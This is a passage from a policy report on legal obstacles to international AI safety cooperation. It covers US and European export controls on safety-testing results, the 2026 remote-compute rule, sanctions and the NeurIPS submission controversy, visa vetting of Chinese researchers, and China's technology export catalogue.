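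Bloomfield and colleagues point out that each stage can produce controlled information. The Commerce rules cover proprietary information about producing ricin or the 1918 influenza virus. The State Department's rules cover technical data on agents designed or modified for military use, such as weaponised anthrax. The exclusions seldom apply to a company's confidential tests. Even material drawn entirely from public sources may not be exempt, since a model can combine public facts into something new.

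Many of the people best able to do this work are foreign. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a paper in *Science*, written by researchers at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and Britain, that exposed weaknesses in how DNA suppliers screen their orders and helped to fix them. If an American tester emails controlled results to a British colleague in Palo Alto, that counts as an export to Britain. Getting permission can take a month or more, while companies under competitive pressure try to finish their tests within weeks. A company can delay its product, use only American testers and accept a worse test, or risk breaking the law.

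The problem is narrower for Western experts than this account first suggests. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the Commerce Department's rules require no licence for certain biological technologies going to members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological weapons materials. A Canadian or a German can therefore see much of the material without delay. The Commerce and State Departments can also issue permits that last several years, so a company need not apply for every exchange with the same expert. Harder cases arise under the State Department's rules, whose exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover biological agents.

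Bloomfield and colleagues do not count how often these rules have delayed a test or excluded anyone, so the frequency is unclear. The best sign that the problem is real is OpenAI's complaint to the White House in October 2025 about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI asked for a general authorisation covering tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It has an interest in lighter regulation, but a company that wanted to avoid testing would be unlikely to ask for permission to do more of it.

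Chinese experts have almost no legal way to receive export-controlled knowledge from the United States. China does not belong to the Australia Group, so sharing controlled biological technology with them requires a Commerce licence. The United States also maintains an arms embargo on China, which makes State Department approval almost impossible to get. Commerce makes an exception for foreign agencies that work with the American or an allied government on biodefence or on preventing the spread of weapons. A Chinese ministry could use it only by joining such a programme, and it would not help a university.

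Joint testing would therefore probably have to leave out the dangerous content. Each country's experts could write their own questions and keep the answer keys at home. They could then compare the models' scores, how they chose the questions, and how hard they pushed the models to answer. Nobody needs this information to produce a pathogen, so most of it should be EAR99 at worst. The results would be harder to compare, though, because neither side could check the other's questions.

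Bloomfield and colleagues note that a developer might itself be responsible for an illegal export if its public model gave controlled information to foreigners, which is a good reason to test the model before release. They would keep the controls but add an exception for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. The exception would be limited to experts from low-risk countries, so it would help the British tester in Palo Alto but almost certainly not Chinese experts.

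### Helping with weapons and military intelligence

US export rules can restrict a person's conduct even if nothing on the control list changes hands. Under section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations, a "US person" may not support work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or certain military-intelligence activities without a licence. The term includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies wherever they are, and anyone physically in the United States.

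Support is defined broadly here, covering any service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the design or production of a biological weapon. An American tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen could wonder whether this counts as assisting with the design. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not, because checking a model for danger is very different from building a weapon, but they want the bureau to confirm this in writing. Until it does, testers who fear prison have some reason to ask the model fewer questions.

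The military-intelligence part is more likely to matter in exchanges with China. An American who knowingly helped a Chinese military-intelligence unit make its AI system more reliable would need a licence, even if all the advice came from published papers. Advising a civilian laboratory at a university that also does military research does not automatically count as helping such a unit. The American would have to consider what the laboratory does and who will use the work, which is difficult to establish from abroad.

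### Lending computing power

Some Chinese safety researchers may need powerful chips more than information. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but for years it let Chinese users rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

The rule of 19 November 2026 narrows that freedom. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will provide a significant volume of computing to an entity with its headquarters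 or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. Those already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one or face restrictions on future exports.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

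The bureau announced an exemption for commercial recommender systems but none for safety research. Most safety research will be too small to need a licence anyway. An experiment that examines a model's internals on 64 H100s would use about a twelfth of the limit. A project that trained large models from scratch to test whether a safety method still worked could exceed the limit and need a licence. The bureau will judge applications case by case, so the applicant could argue that the purpose was safety.

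The limit could still affect small loans of computing power if they come from a large provider. Morrison Foerster warns that the limit can apply across several linked data centres, and advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. If the bureau adds up those customers' computing use, a cloud company close to the limit might turn away a Shanghai safety team to avoid the paperwork.

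The rule is aimed at data centres abroad. It appears not to cover a Berkeley group that lets a Tsinghua colleague run an experiment on chips the university bought and keeps in California. It also appears not to cover a Chinese student using Mila's cluster for Mila's own research, because the test is where the organisation is headquartered, not the user's nationality.

### British and European rules

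Britain and the European Union also control "intangible transfers", meaning technology that people send by email, upload to a shared server or, in some cases, describe over the telephone. The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 and Britain's Export Control Order 2008 both exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research". The research exemption is narrower than its American counterpart because it covers only work that aims mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles rather than a specific practical goal. An Oxford team that builds a practical test for biological risk might not qualify, even if it plans to publish everything. This makes no difference to most alignment research, which is not on the control lists.

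Neither Britain nor the EU has a general deemed-export rule. A Chinese doctoral student at Oxford can normally learn controlled technology in the laboratory without an export licence, although sending it to Shanghai may require one, and stricter rules apply if the university knows the technology is intended for weapons. American law can still apply, because the Bureau of Industry and Security claims authority over items of American origin wherever they are. If the student's supervisor received controlled technology from a laboratory in Boston, passing it on to China would need permission from the American government as well as the British.

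## Sanctions law and scientific conferences

Unlike most export controls, which depend on what someone sends, sanctions depend on who receives it, and they cover services as well as goods and information. In 2003, for example, the US government told a scientific publisher that correcting the grammar of an Iranian author's paper could break the law. In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the three most prestigious AI research conferences, announced that sanctions law required it to refuse papers from a group of institutions that seemed to include some of China's best-known technology companies. The law did not require most of these refusals, and NeurIPS corrected the rule within four days, but some Chinese countermeasures stayed in place after that.

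### What sanctions forbid

The main statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* allows the President, after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, to block or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) writes and enforces the detailed rules.

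Some sanctions cover almost all dealings with a country or region. AIST, an American society for steel engineers, lists Cuba, Iran, North Korea and three regions of Ukraine, but not China, in its *Commerce Prohibition Policy for OFAC Sanctioned Countries* (2026). An American may deal with a Chinese researcher unless the Treasury has listed that researcher or the organisation they represent. In its *Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) Regulations*, Stony Brook University tells staff that sanctions do not affect most university research.

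The strictest list is that of "Specially Designated Nationals", or SDNs. Americans must freeze any SDN property they hold, and may not do business with SDNs or provide them with services, even for free. The Treasury also lists companies it links to China's military industry, but that listing only bars Americans from trading in the companies' shares and other securities. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on this securities list but are not SDNs.

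The maximum civil penalty under the statute is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, before adjustment for inflation. The government can impose it without proving intent, and a wilful violation is a crime. A non-profit that handles thousands of papers therefore has good reason to be cautious.

### When editing a paper counts as a service

Peer review and editing help an author, so they could count as forbidden services if the author is under sanctions. Congress limited such restrictions in 1988 with the Berman Amendment, which bars the President from regulating the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as publications and films. Congress extended the exemption in 1994 to every format, including electronic ones, but some information under export controls remains outside it.

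OFAC reads the amendment's exemption narrowly, as protecting existing works but not allowing an American to help create a work or substantially improve one. An appeals court upheld this reading in *United States v. Amirnazmi*, a criminal case about software and Iran that was the first appeal to test it after 1994.

This narrow reading caused a dispute with publishers in 2003. On 30 September OFAC told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes many engineering and computing journals, that its editors might need a licence to reorder sentences or correct grammar in Iranian manuscripts. They could still print papers unedited, according to the American Historical Association (2004). Berman called OFAC's position "patently absurd", because such editing is part of publishing.

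OFAC largely reversed its position in a new letter to IEEE on 2 April 2004. Ordinary peer review needed no licence, OFAC (2004) reasoned, because a reviewer may point out a flaw, even in the theory or the mathematics, but the author decides whether and how to fix it. Copy editing needed no licence either. But OFAC still considered a "collaborative interaction" between an American scholar and an author in a sanctioned country to be a prohibited service if it led to co-authorship "or the equivalent thereof".

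The letter did not satisfy publishers, partly because it described only IEEE's procedures and partly because they denied that OFAC had any authority to license publishing. In December 2004 OFAC issued general licences for a wider range of publishing work with authors in Cuba, Iran and Sudan, though not with those countries' governments. These licences do not cover Chinese companies on the SDN list.

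In 2019, after the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers. The concern was that sending them an unpublished manuscript might count as sending technology to a listed company. Commerce then clarified that its export rules did not restrict peer review, and IEEE lifted the ban, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis for people who work in AI.

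### NeurIPS, 23 to 27 March 2026

NeurIPS had 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Its main 2026 meeting is in Sydney, but American sanctions law applies wherever it meets because a foundation based in California runs it.

On 23 March, the foundation published its handbook for authors and reviewers. It stated that American law forbids providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to anyone representing a sanctioned institution, and added: "we are unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions." Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions. According to Baptista, a Reuters correspondent in Shanghai, it had already refused papers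 from SDNs in practice.

Most of the trouble came from the handbook's link to OFAC's general search tool, which covers the securities list and others as well as SDNs. A reader who searched for "Huawei" would find it there and conclude that the company could not submit. Reuters pointed out that Huawei had previously sponsored the conference.

The number of Chinese institutions affected is uncertain. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) gives a figure of about 873 Chinese entities but describes them all as SDNs. If that is right, the later correction did not readmit them. The Wire China found dozens of Chinese entities in the wider database, including large telecoms firms and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The mistaken link therefore probably shut out dozens of Chinese entities that the correction readmitted. Most of the 873 probably had no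 plans to submit an AI paper, since the SDN list often targets militants and drug traffickers.

The rule would have excluded few of the Chinese institutions that do most safety research. According to a summary published with Caixin Global's report, no Chinese universities were on the Treasury's list. OFAC's tool does not search the Entity List, so it would not have flagged Zhipu or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. But the handbook also referred to "trade restrictions", so an author at either place could not be sure whether the rule applied to them. The rule also seemed to exclude collaborators of sanctioned companies, so a Tsinghua professor with a co-author at Huawei had more reason to worry.

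On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main academic society for computing, asked all Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting to NeurIPS or reviewing for it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its catalogue of recommended conferences and journals if NeurIPS did not correct the rule promptly, *Guangming Daily* (2026) reported. The Chinese Association of Automation joined the boycott call, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

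The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the largest federation of the country's scientific societies, condemned NeurIPS on 26 March for bringing "political hegemony" into academic life. Some researchers outside China also protested. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, refused to review for the conference that year. NeurIPS first replied on X with a vague post that did not clearly apologize.

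CAST announced its measures on Friday 27 March. It stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the money to Chinese conferences and to international ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. It also stopped accepting NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work in applications to its own programmes. However, it would still recognise such a paper's academic influence if a Chinese national society had evaluated it.

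NeurIPS apologised later the same day. In a statement still posted on the page for *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), it admitted linking to a tool that covered far more restrictions than it had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. This is plausible, because the corrected rule matched its earlier practice. The timing suggests that the boycott at least sped up the correction. Chinese researchers had considerable leverage because, by one count cited by The Wire China, China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025.

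### What the law required

Under the corrected clause in its *Institutional Eligibility*, NeurIPS refuses submissions from SDNs and from anyone it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN", but promises to consider submissions from everyone else. The clause mistakenly places OFAC in the State Department rather than the Treasury, which suggests that nobody with much experience of sanctions law checked the final text.

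| Author's institution | Rule of 23 March | Corrected rule | What the law appears to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the SDN list | Refused | Refused | A ban on most dealings, though possibly not on peer review |
| On the Treasury's securities list, such as Huawei | Apparently refused | Considered | Nothing that affects submissions |
| On the Entity List, such as the Beijing Academy | Unclear | Apparently considered | No bar on papers meant for publication |

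The original rule went further than the law required for companies on the securities list, because a ban on buying Huawei's bonds has nothing to do with reviewing its papers. NeurIPS more or less admitted this.

It is less clear whether NeurIPS has to refuse SDNs. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* treats refusal as a strict legal requirement but acknowledges that no court has decided whether peer review is a prohibited service. OFAC's 2004 letter supports a looser reading. It allowed IEEE to review and copy-edit papers from sanctioned countries "or from an author with whom transactions are otherwise prohibited", a phrase that seems to include SDNs. According to *OFAC 31 CFR 595.206*, a legal commentary, the exemption for informational materials means the same thing across sanctions programmes.

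A conference gives a successful author more than a journal does, including a place on the programme and a chance to meet employers. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at public conferences was not a prohibited service under certain conditions, which ruled out payments and technical assistance, but it described that decision as narrow. A careful lawyer could reasonably advise NeurIPS to refuse SDNs, but the conference overstated the law's clarity when it said the law "strictly" prohibits reviewing their papers.

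NeurIPS could ask OFAC for a ruling or a licence. Yasser Roudi of King's College London told The Transmitter (*Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, 2026) that the organisers should have disclosed in the handbook whether they had tried. Without a ruling, the current rule depends on the foundation's legal judgement, which could change with its lawyers or with OFAC's enforcement. IEEE was in a stronger position in 2019 because the responsible department had clarified its rules.

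The word "affiliated" could also exclude people whom the law does not. For example, a professor with a part-time post at a company on the SDN list might submit a paper based entirely on university work. The law forbids services to the company, but NeurIPS could refuse the paper because of the affiliation alone.

Some researchers want the foundation to leave the United States. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called this "the natural solution to a lot of problems". The foundation would have to move its legal home and much of its organisation, not just its meetings. Its American staff and reviewers would still have to obey sanctions as individuals.

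### After the correction

The Wire China reported in April that, even after the apology, CAST still refused to count papers from the 2026 conference when assessing scientists' work. There is no sign that CAST restored the travel money either. CAST controls its own grants and awards but does not decide whom a university promotes, so the measures are narrower than some accounts suggest. A researcher at Tsinghua could still submit a paper without breaking either country's law.

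Many Chinese researchers may have chosen not to submit papers. A Chinese scientist who had overseen other reviewers as an area chair told The Wire China that many colleagues would stay away because submitting might look "politically incorrect" at home and damage their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because co-authors in other places and companies had different interests. Full papers were due on 6 May, according to NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026), so authors had less than six weeks after the correction to decide.

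Two senior Tencent researchers declined senior roles at the conference, and a University of Illinois professor declined to review for the first time since 2020, according to Caixin Global's summary. Tan welcomed the correction but still objected to American control over academic publishing. It is unclear how many of those who withdrew came back. The committee for the December meeting still includes people from Peking University and Ant Group, so Chinese institutions have not left the organisation altogether.

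No public figures seem to show how many Chinese researchers submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2026, and there are no attendance figures yet because the conference begins on 6 December. NeurIPS (2026) received 454 valid proposals for workshops (smaller meetings on particular topics), significantly more than in 2025, but did not break them down by country. The total could have risen even if many Chinese organisers stayed away, particularly since the conference now has three sites.

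The dispute also encouraged China to build up its own conferences. In the following weeks, CAST and other national bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making them more competitive, according to a scientist involved in one of the conferences. If the effort succeeds, more Chinese safety work may appear first at conferences that few Western researchers attend. Western researchers could still read the papers online but would have fewer chances to question their authors in person.

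Some American researchers are just as cautious about going to China. Ren Mengye of New York University, the communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Sanctions law does not forbid such a talk unless the host is an SDN or acts for one.

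## Visas and security vetting of Chinese researchers

When Chinese researchers apply for visas to join Western laboratories, the United States bases much of its decision on where they have studied or worked, while Britain looks more closely at what they intend to do. Governments publish few figures on visa vetting, and almost none that separate AI from other sciences.

### Proclamation 10043

The main American rule is Trump's *Proclamation 10043* (2020), which took effect on 1 June 2020. It bars people who meet three conditions:

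1. They are Chinese citizens applying for an F visa, which is for students, or a J visa, which is for exchange visitors such as visiting scholars.
2. They plan to study or do research above undergraduate level.
3. They have studied, worked or done research at an organisation in China that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, or they currently receive money from one.

The proclamation defines military-civil fusion as China's effort to acquire foreign technology and divert it to military use. The third condition has no time limit, so a degree from twenty years ago can count, and the government does not have to suspect the applicant of anything. *Students hit out at US visa refusals* (Zhu, 2021), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes a refusal note that gave the reason as "attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology".

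Permanent residents are exempt, as are the spouses of American citizens and anyone whose entry the government considers in the national interest. People whose field would not contribute to military-civil fusion are also exempt. This last exemption may not help safety researchers, because the State Department has named AI as a field that the proclamation covers, according to Law and Border, an American immigration lawyer's website. The department has not published the list of exempt fields, so an applicant who wants to study how models deceive their users can't know whether a consulate will treat that work as AI or as an exempt field.

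The government does not publish the list of Chinese organisations either. Law and Border names the "Seven Sons of National Defence" as the most likely candidates, followed by universities on the Entity List, such as Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. But more than 150 Chinese universities, including Tsinghua and Peking, have credentials for secret weapons research, and a State Department paper described these as critical to military-civil fusion too. The government could therefore refuse a visa to a Tsinghua graduate even though Tsinghua is not on the lists that American research funders use.

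The proclamation does not apply to work visas or to the visitor visas normally used for conferences and business meetings. A Harbin graduate may therefore be unable to take a doctorate at Berkeley but could still be eligible for a job at OpenAI, where much of the work is secret. Applicants for any visa may also face a separate security check, Visas Mantis, which is meant to identify people who might illegally export sensitive technology. Law and Border reports that these checks have sometimes taken more than a year, and that one client waited eight years.

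The proclamation lasts until a president ends it. The Biden administration kept enforcing it, and it was apparently still in force in early December 2026.

### How many people it has stopped

| Period | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| June to 8 September 2020 | More than 1,000 | Existing visas revoked under the proclamation |
| Fiscal 2021 | 1,964 | Visas refused under the proclamation |
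| Fiscal 2023 | 1,209 | Applications for temporary visas found ineligible under all entry proclamations |
| Fiscal 2024 | 1,102 | The same |

The 2020 figure comes from a State Department statement carried by The Express Tribune, and the 2021 figure from Law and Border. Later official tables do not count Proclamation 10043 separately. The State Department's 2023 table and the 2024 edition of its *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* each give one total for all proclamations that suspend entry, so refusals under Proclamation 10043 cannot have exceeded those totals.

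Zhu cites a higher estimate from researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who expected that the proclamation could block 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year, about a fifth of new Chinese enrolments in American graduate programmes in science and engineering. Consulates may have applied the rule more narrowly than the researchers assumed. Graduates of Harbin and similar universities may also have heard about the refusals and stopped applying, in which case the official count would leave out much of the effect. A former State Department official expected consulates to send doubtful cases for further checks rather than refuse them, and a student can lose a place through a long delay without being refused under the proclamation.

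### Revocations since May 2025

On 28 May 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or "studying in critical fields". He also promised to scrutinize future applicants from China and Hong Kong more closely. GBH noted in *Rubio says U.S. will aggressively revoke visas for many Chinese students* (2025) that he did not define the critical fields, and guessed that he meant subjects like semiconductors and aerospace. AI would fit just as well. According to Axios' *U.S. to begin revoking visas for Chinese students* (2025), China told the United States to correct its mistake immediately, while a State Department spokesperson defended the measure as a way to keep out people who might threaten national security.

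Trump then changed course, saying that August that the United States would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number it had. This angered some of his supporters. *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), a Fox News opinion article, called on him to reverse the decision, arguing that universities offer "enormous espionage opportunities".

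There is little sign that the government carried out the threatened mass revocations. It revoked about 85,000 visas of all kinds in 2025, including more than 8,000 student visas, according to Fox News' *Trump administration revokes record 85,000 visas in sweeping immigration crackdown*. Drunk driving, assault and theft accounted for almost half of these revocations. The total for Trump's second term had passed 300,000 by 20 October 2026, according to CNA's *Trump administration says it has revoked over 300,000 visas* (2026). These figures cover all nationalities, and the government does not seem to have published a separate one for Chinese students.

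The US issued 40,034 F-1 visas, the main type of student visa, to Chinese citizens between May and August 2025. That was 34% fewer than in the same months of 2024 and 46% below the average of seven earlier years. The count comes from the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration, and is quoted in LaChance's *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (2026). Rubio's announcement cannot explain the whole drop, because the State Department also stopped booking student-visa interviews worldwide for about three weeks that summer, and visas for Indian students fell by 60%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026).

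A researcher who loses a visa has few options. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) explains that Congress has given the State Department authority to issue, refuse and revoke visas, and that Congress's power over immigration is strongest when it decides whom to admit. Courts rarely review a consulate's refusal. Losing a visa does not automatically end a student's right to remain in the United States, but it prevents the student from returning after a trip abroad. A Chinese doctoral student at Berkeley who fears revocation therefore has reason to skip a conference in Sydney, even though Australia would let the student in.

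### The four-year limit

Foreign students in the United States may normally stay for as long as their course lasts, under a system called "duration of status". On 17 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule to replace this with a fixed period of at most four years. Anyone who needed longer would have had to either ask an immigration officer for an extension or leave the country and apply for a new visa. WashU's *Federal Agency Updates Digest* (2026) adds that the rule would have cut the time students have to leave after finishing from two months to one.

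The rule covered all nationalities and would have been hardest on doctoral students, who do much of the research at American universities. A graduate workers' leader at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called it "unheard-of" to finish a doctorate in four years, according to UE's *Federal Court Overturns Rule Limiting International Higher Ed Workers’ Stays in U.S* (2026). A Chinese student would have had to pass another government review halfway through a project. The department argued that fixed periods would help it catch fraud and security risks.

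The rule never took effect. Judge Dennis Saylor, of the federal district court in Massachusetts, blocked it on 14 September, the day before it was due to start, and struck it down on 16 November. According to NAFSA (2026), an association of international educators and one of the plaintiffs, the judge found the rule arbitrary, partly because the department had not properly considered using its existing student-tracking database instead. He also found that the rule's limits on changing courses and universities exceeded the powers Congress had given the department. On 18 November it was still unknown whether the government would appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026).

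An October proposal to charge universities for Optional Practical Training could do more to keep foreign graduates out of American AI laboratories. The program lets them work in their field after their studies, for up to three years in technical subjects. The department wants universities to pay $70,000 for each student's first application and $30,000 for an extension, according to ifeng.com's *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026). The comment period ended in November, and the department had not issued a final rule by the 24th.

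### Vetting in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands

Under Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, officials vet individual applicants and their research plans. The scheme began in 2007 to keep knowledge about weapons of mass destruction from foreign students. The government added advanced conventional military technology in 2020 and extended the scheme to salaried researchers in 2021. A Chinese citizen who wants to do a doctorate in AI at Oxford must get a certificate from the Foreign Office before applying for a visa. The applicant describes the proposed research and gives details of past studies, publications, funding and referees. Officials judge whether the knowledge could help a foreign weapons programme. Citizens of the United States, Japan and EU countries, among others, are exempt.

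The Foreign Office turned down 1,104 scientists and postgraduates in 2022, up from 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016, according to figures The Guardian obtained in 2023. Part of the increase must come from the scheme's wider scope, and the totals do not show how many of the applicants worked on AI. The British procedure at least lets safety researchers explain their projects. The American proclamation exempts harmless fields, but applicants cannot see which fields those are.

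Since May 2024 Canada's federal research councils have refused grants for work on sensitive technologies, including AI, if a researcher on the project has ties to any of about a hundred listed foreign institutions. Canadian officials can also refuse entry on security grounds. In December 2023 a federal court upheld their refusal to admit a Chinese engineer who had studied at Beihang University and wanted to do a doctorate at Waterloo. The judge accepted that China might later press him into passing on what he learned, although there was no evidence that he had spied before. In 2025 the Dutch government published a draft law that would require researchers and master's students to be screened before universities gave them access to sensitive technology.

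### Where students and researchers have gone

The best-known figures on Chinese students in the United States come from *Open Doors*, a yearly survey by the Institute of International Education that covers all subjects. It counted 254,458 in the 2025/26 academic year, including recent graduates in practical training, according to Huxiu's *中国赴美留学本科生跌回2012年规模* (2026). That was 4.3% fewer than a year earlier and almost a third below the 2019/20 peak. The number of Chinese graduate students fell by 16.8% in a single year. Mathematics and computing accounted for 23.3% of Chinese students, or roughly 59,000 people, though most of them were presumably not training to be AI researchers.

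It is difficult to attribute much of this decline to Proclamation 10043. The pandemic began at almost the same time and kept borders closed far longer than most laboratories. The number of Indian graduate students fell by 34.4% in 2025/26, twice as fast as the Chinese number, although the proclamation does not apply to Indians. In a separate survey in autumn 2026, 809 American institutions reported 15% fewer new foreign students than a year earlier (The Korea Times, *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%*, 2026). They cited visa applications, travel restrictions, cost and competition from other countries.

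Evidence on AI researchers in particular comes mainly from conference papers. MacroPolo, a former think tank in Chicago, traced the careers of authors whose papers NeurIPS accepted in 2019 and 2022, using the country of their first degree as a proxy for nationality. China's share of these leading researchers rose from 29% to 47% between the two conferences. The share working in China rose from 11% to 28%, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. China built up its universities and AI companies in those years, so many researchers may have stayed for good jobs at home rather than because of visa refusals.

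In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 Chinese researchers from MacroPolo's first sample who had been working at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 still were. All of them had arrived before the proclamation, so the finding doesn't show who has been able to enter since. A study of DeepSeek by Stanford's Hoover Institution the same year found that more than half of the roughly 200 researchers behind the company's main papers had never studied or worked outside China. None of these studies separates safety researchers from the rest of the field.

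### Conferences with more than one site

NeurIPS added a second official site in Mexico City to its 2025 meeting in San Diego. The organisers cited the conference's rapid growth and some participants' difficulty getting visas. Visa problems also affect other nationalities and host countries. Canada refused visas to many African researchers who wanted to attend NeurIPS in Montreal in 2018. ICLR, another leading AI conference, then chose Addis Ababa for its 2020 meeting, but the pandemic forced it online.

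A second conference site lets people present their papers in person without entering a country that might refuse them, but it is less useful for meeting particular colleagues. A Chinese author who went to Mexico City could not talk privately over dinner with an Anthropic engineer who had gone to San Diego.

### The security case and its critics

The proclamation states that China uses some students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property". Christopher Wray, a former FBI director, told a Senate committee that almost every FBI field office was seeing such collectors among professors, scientists and students. He also thought universities were naive about this. Law and Border opposes the proclamation but says that Visas Mantis checks have caught scientists who concealed their ties to the Chinese military.

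*Spy Schools* (2017), by the journalist Daniel Golden, describes one of the best-documented cases, which involved published science rather than secrets. Liu Ruopeng, a Chinese doctoral student at Duke University, worked in a laboratory that designed materials to bend microwaves around an object. He arranged for former colleagues from China to visit, and they photographed the equipment and later built a copy. Liu later founded a technology company in Shenzhen. The FBI investigated, but prosecutors brought no charges, and Liu denied wrongdoing. The case shows that a visitor can learn a lot in an open laboratory without necessarily breaking the law, which is the strongest reason to control entry as well as exports.

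In the most serious AI case, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. The proclamation would not have stopped Ding, because Google hired him in 2019, before the ban existed, and the ban does not cover company employees. The stolen files did not concern safety research.

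The White House promised in 2020 that the proclamation would not affect students who came for legitimate reasons. The website Law and Border argues that the text makes no such distinction, because having attended certain universities is enough to bar a student. It favors more money for counter-espionage investigations and better screening of individuals, as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has recommended. Better screening would require staff who understand the research, and consulates have few.

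Critics also point out that keeping Chinese researchers out harms American science. If most Chinese researchers who come to the United States stay there, as Carnegie's figures suggest, refusing a visa more often deprives an American laboratory of a scientist than it prevents China from gaining one. Brookings adds that most universities could not practically run separate laboratories for students with the right citizenship. Researchers who return to China can pass on what they learned abroad, but they also bring Chinese methods and contacts to the United States when they come. Golden told an interviewer that American agencies try to recruit some of the same students as spies.

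A doctoral student from Harbin might learn at Berkeley how to test a model for deception and later use the method at a Chinese company. The same student could also learn to train more capable models. The proclamation contains no public criteria for officials to distinguish between the two kinds of research.

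## China's own limits on what and who may leave

A Chinese engineer with a valid American visa may still need Beijing's permission to leave China. China also controls which technology and data may go abroad, and it tightened several of these rules in the second half of 2026. The rules affect companies more than universities. In a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues found that Beijing avoids blanket rules for academic research and prefers flexible tools that let it stay open where it wants to.

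### Two kinds of export licence

The Export Control Law of 2020 covers weapons, nuclear items and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The commerce ministry oversees which technologies count as dual-use and which countries and users may receive them, according to *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), translated by Georgetown University's CSET. Article 2 of the law applies to transfers out of China and to Chinese citizens and organisations that supply controlled items to foreigners. A professor in Beijing could therefore break the law by giving controlled technology to an American visitor, much as an American could break US law through a deemed export.

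China's commerce and science ministries jointly issue a catalogue that covers civilian technology. Technologies listed as "prohibited" may not leave China, while "restricted" ones need a licence, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). Under the ministries' July 2025 notice, dual-use technology falls under the export-control system instead. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, treats the licences under the two systems as separate.

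The 2025 edition, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), prohibits 23 technologies and restricts 109. Its AI entries look dated. They cover Chinese speech synthesis, software that marks exams, and algorithms that recommend content to each user, and none mentions large language models or weights. But one entry restricts "interactive interface technology" that uses AI for Chinese, and another restricts software that translates from Chinese above a certain quality. Read literally, either could cover a modern chatbot. Chinese companies have published the weights of many chatbot models, so the ministries apparently do not read the entries that way.

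The cybersecurity entries matter more for safety work because they restrict technology that testers may use to measure whether a model could carry out a cyberattack. They cover technology for finding software vulnerabilities and for writing and injecting malicious code.

China's regulations on technology imports and exports set out how to get a licence for restricted technology:

1. The exporter applies to the commerce authorities, who consult science officials and have 30 working days to decide.
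2. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent. Only then may the exporter begin substantive negotiations with the foreign partner and sign a contract.
3. The exporter submits the signed contract, and officials have another 15 working days to decide on the licence itself.

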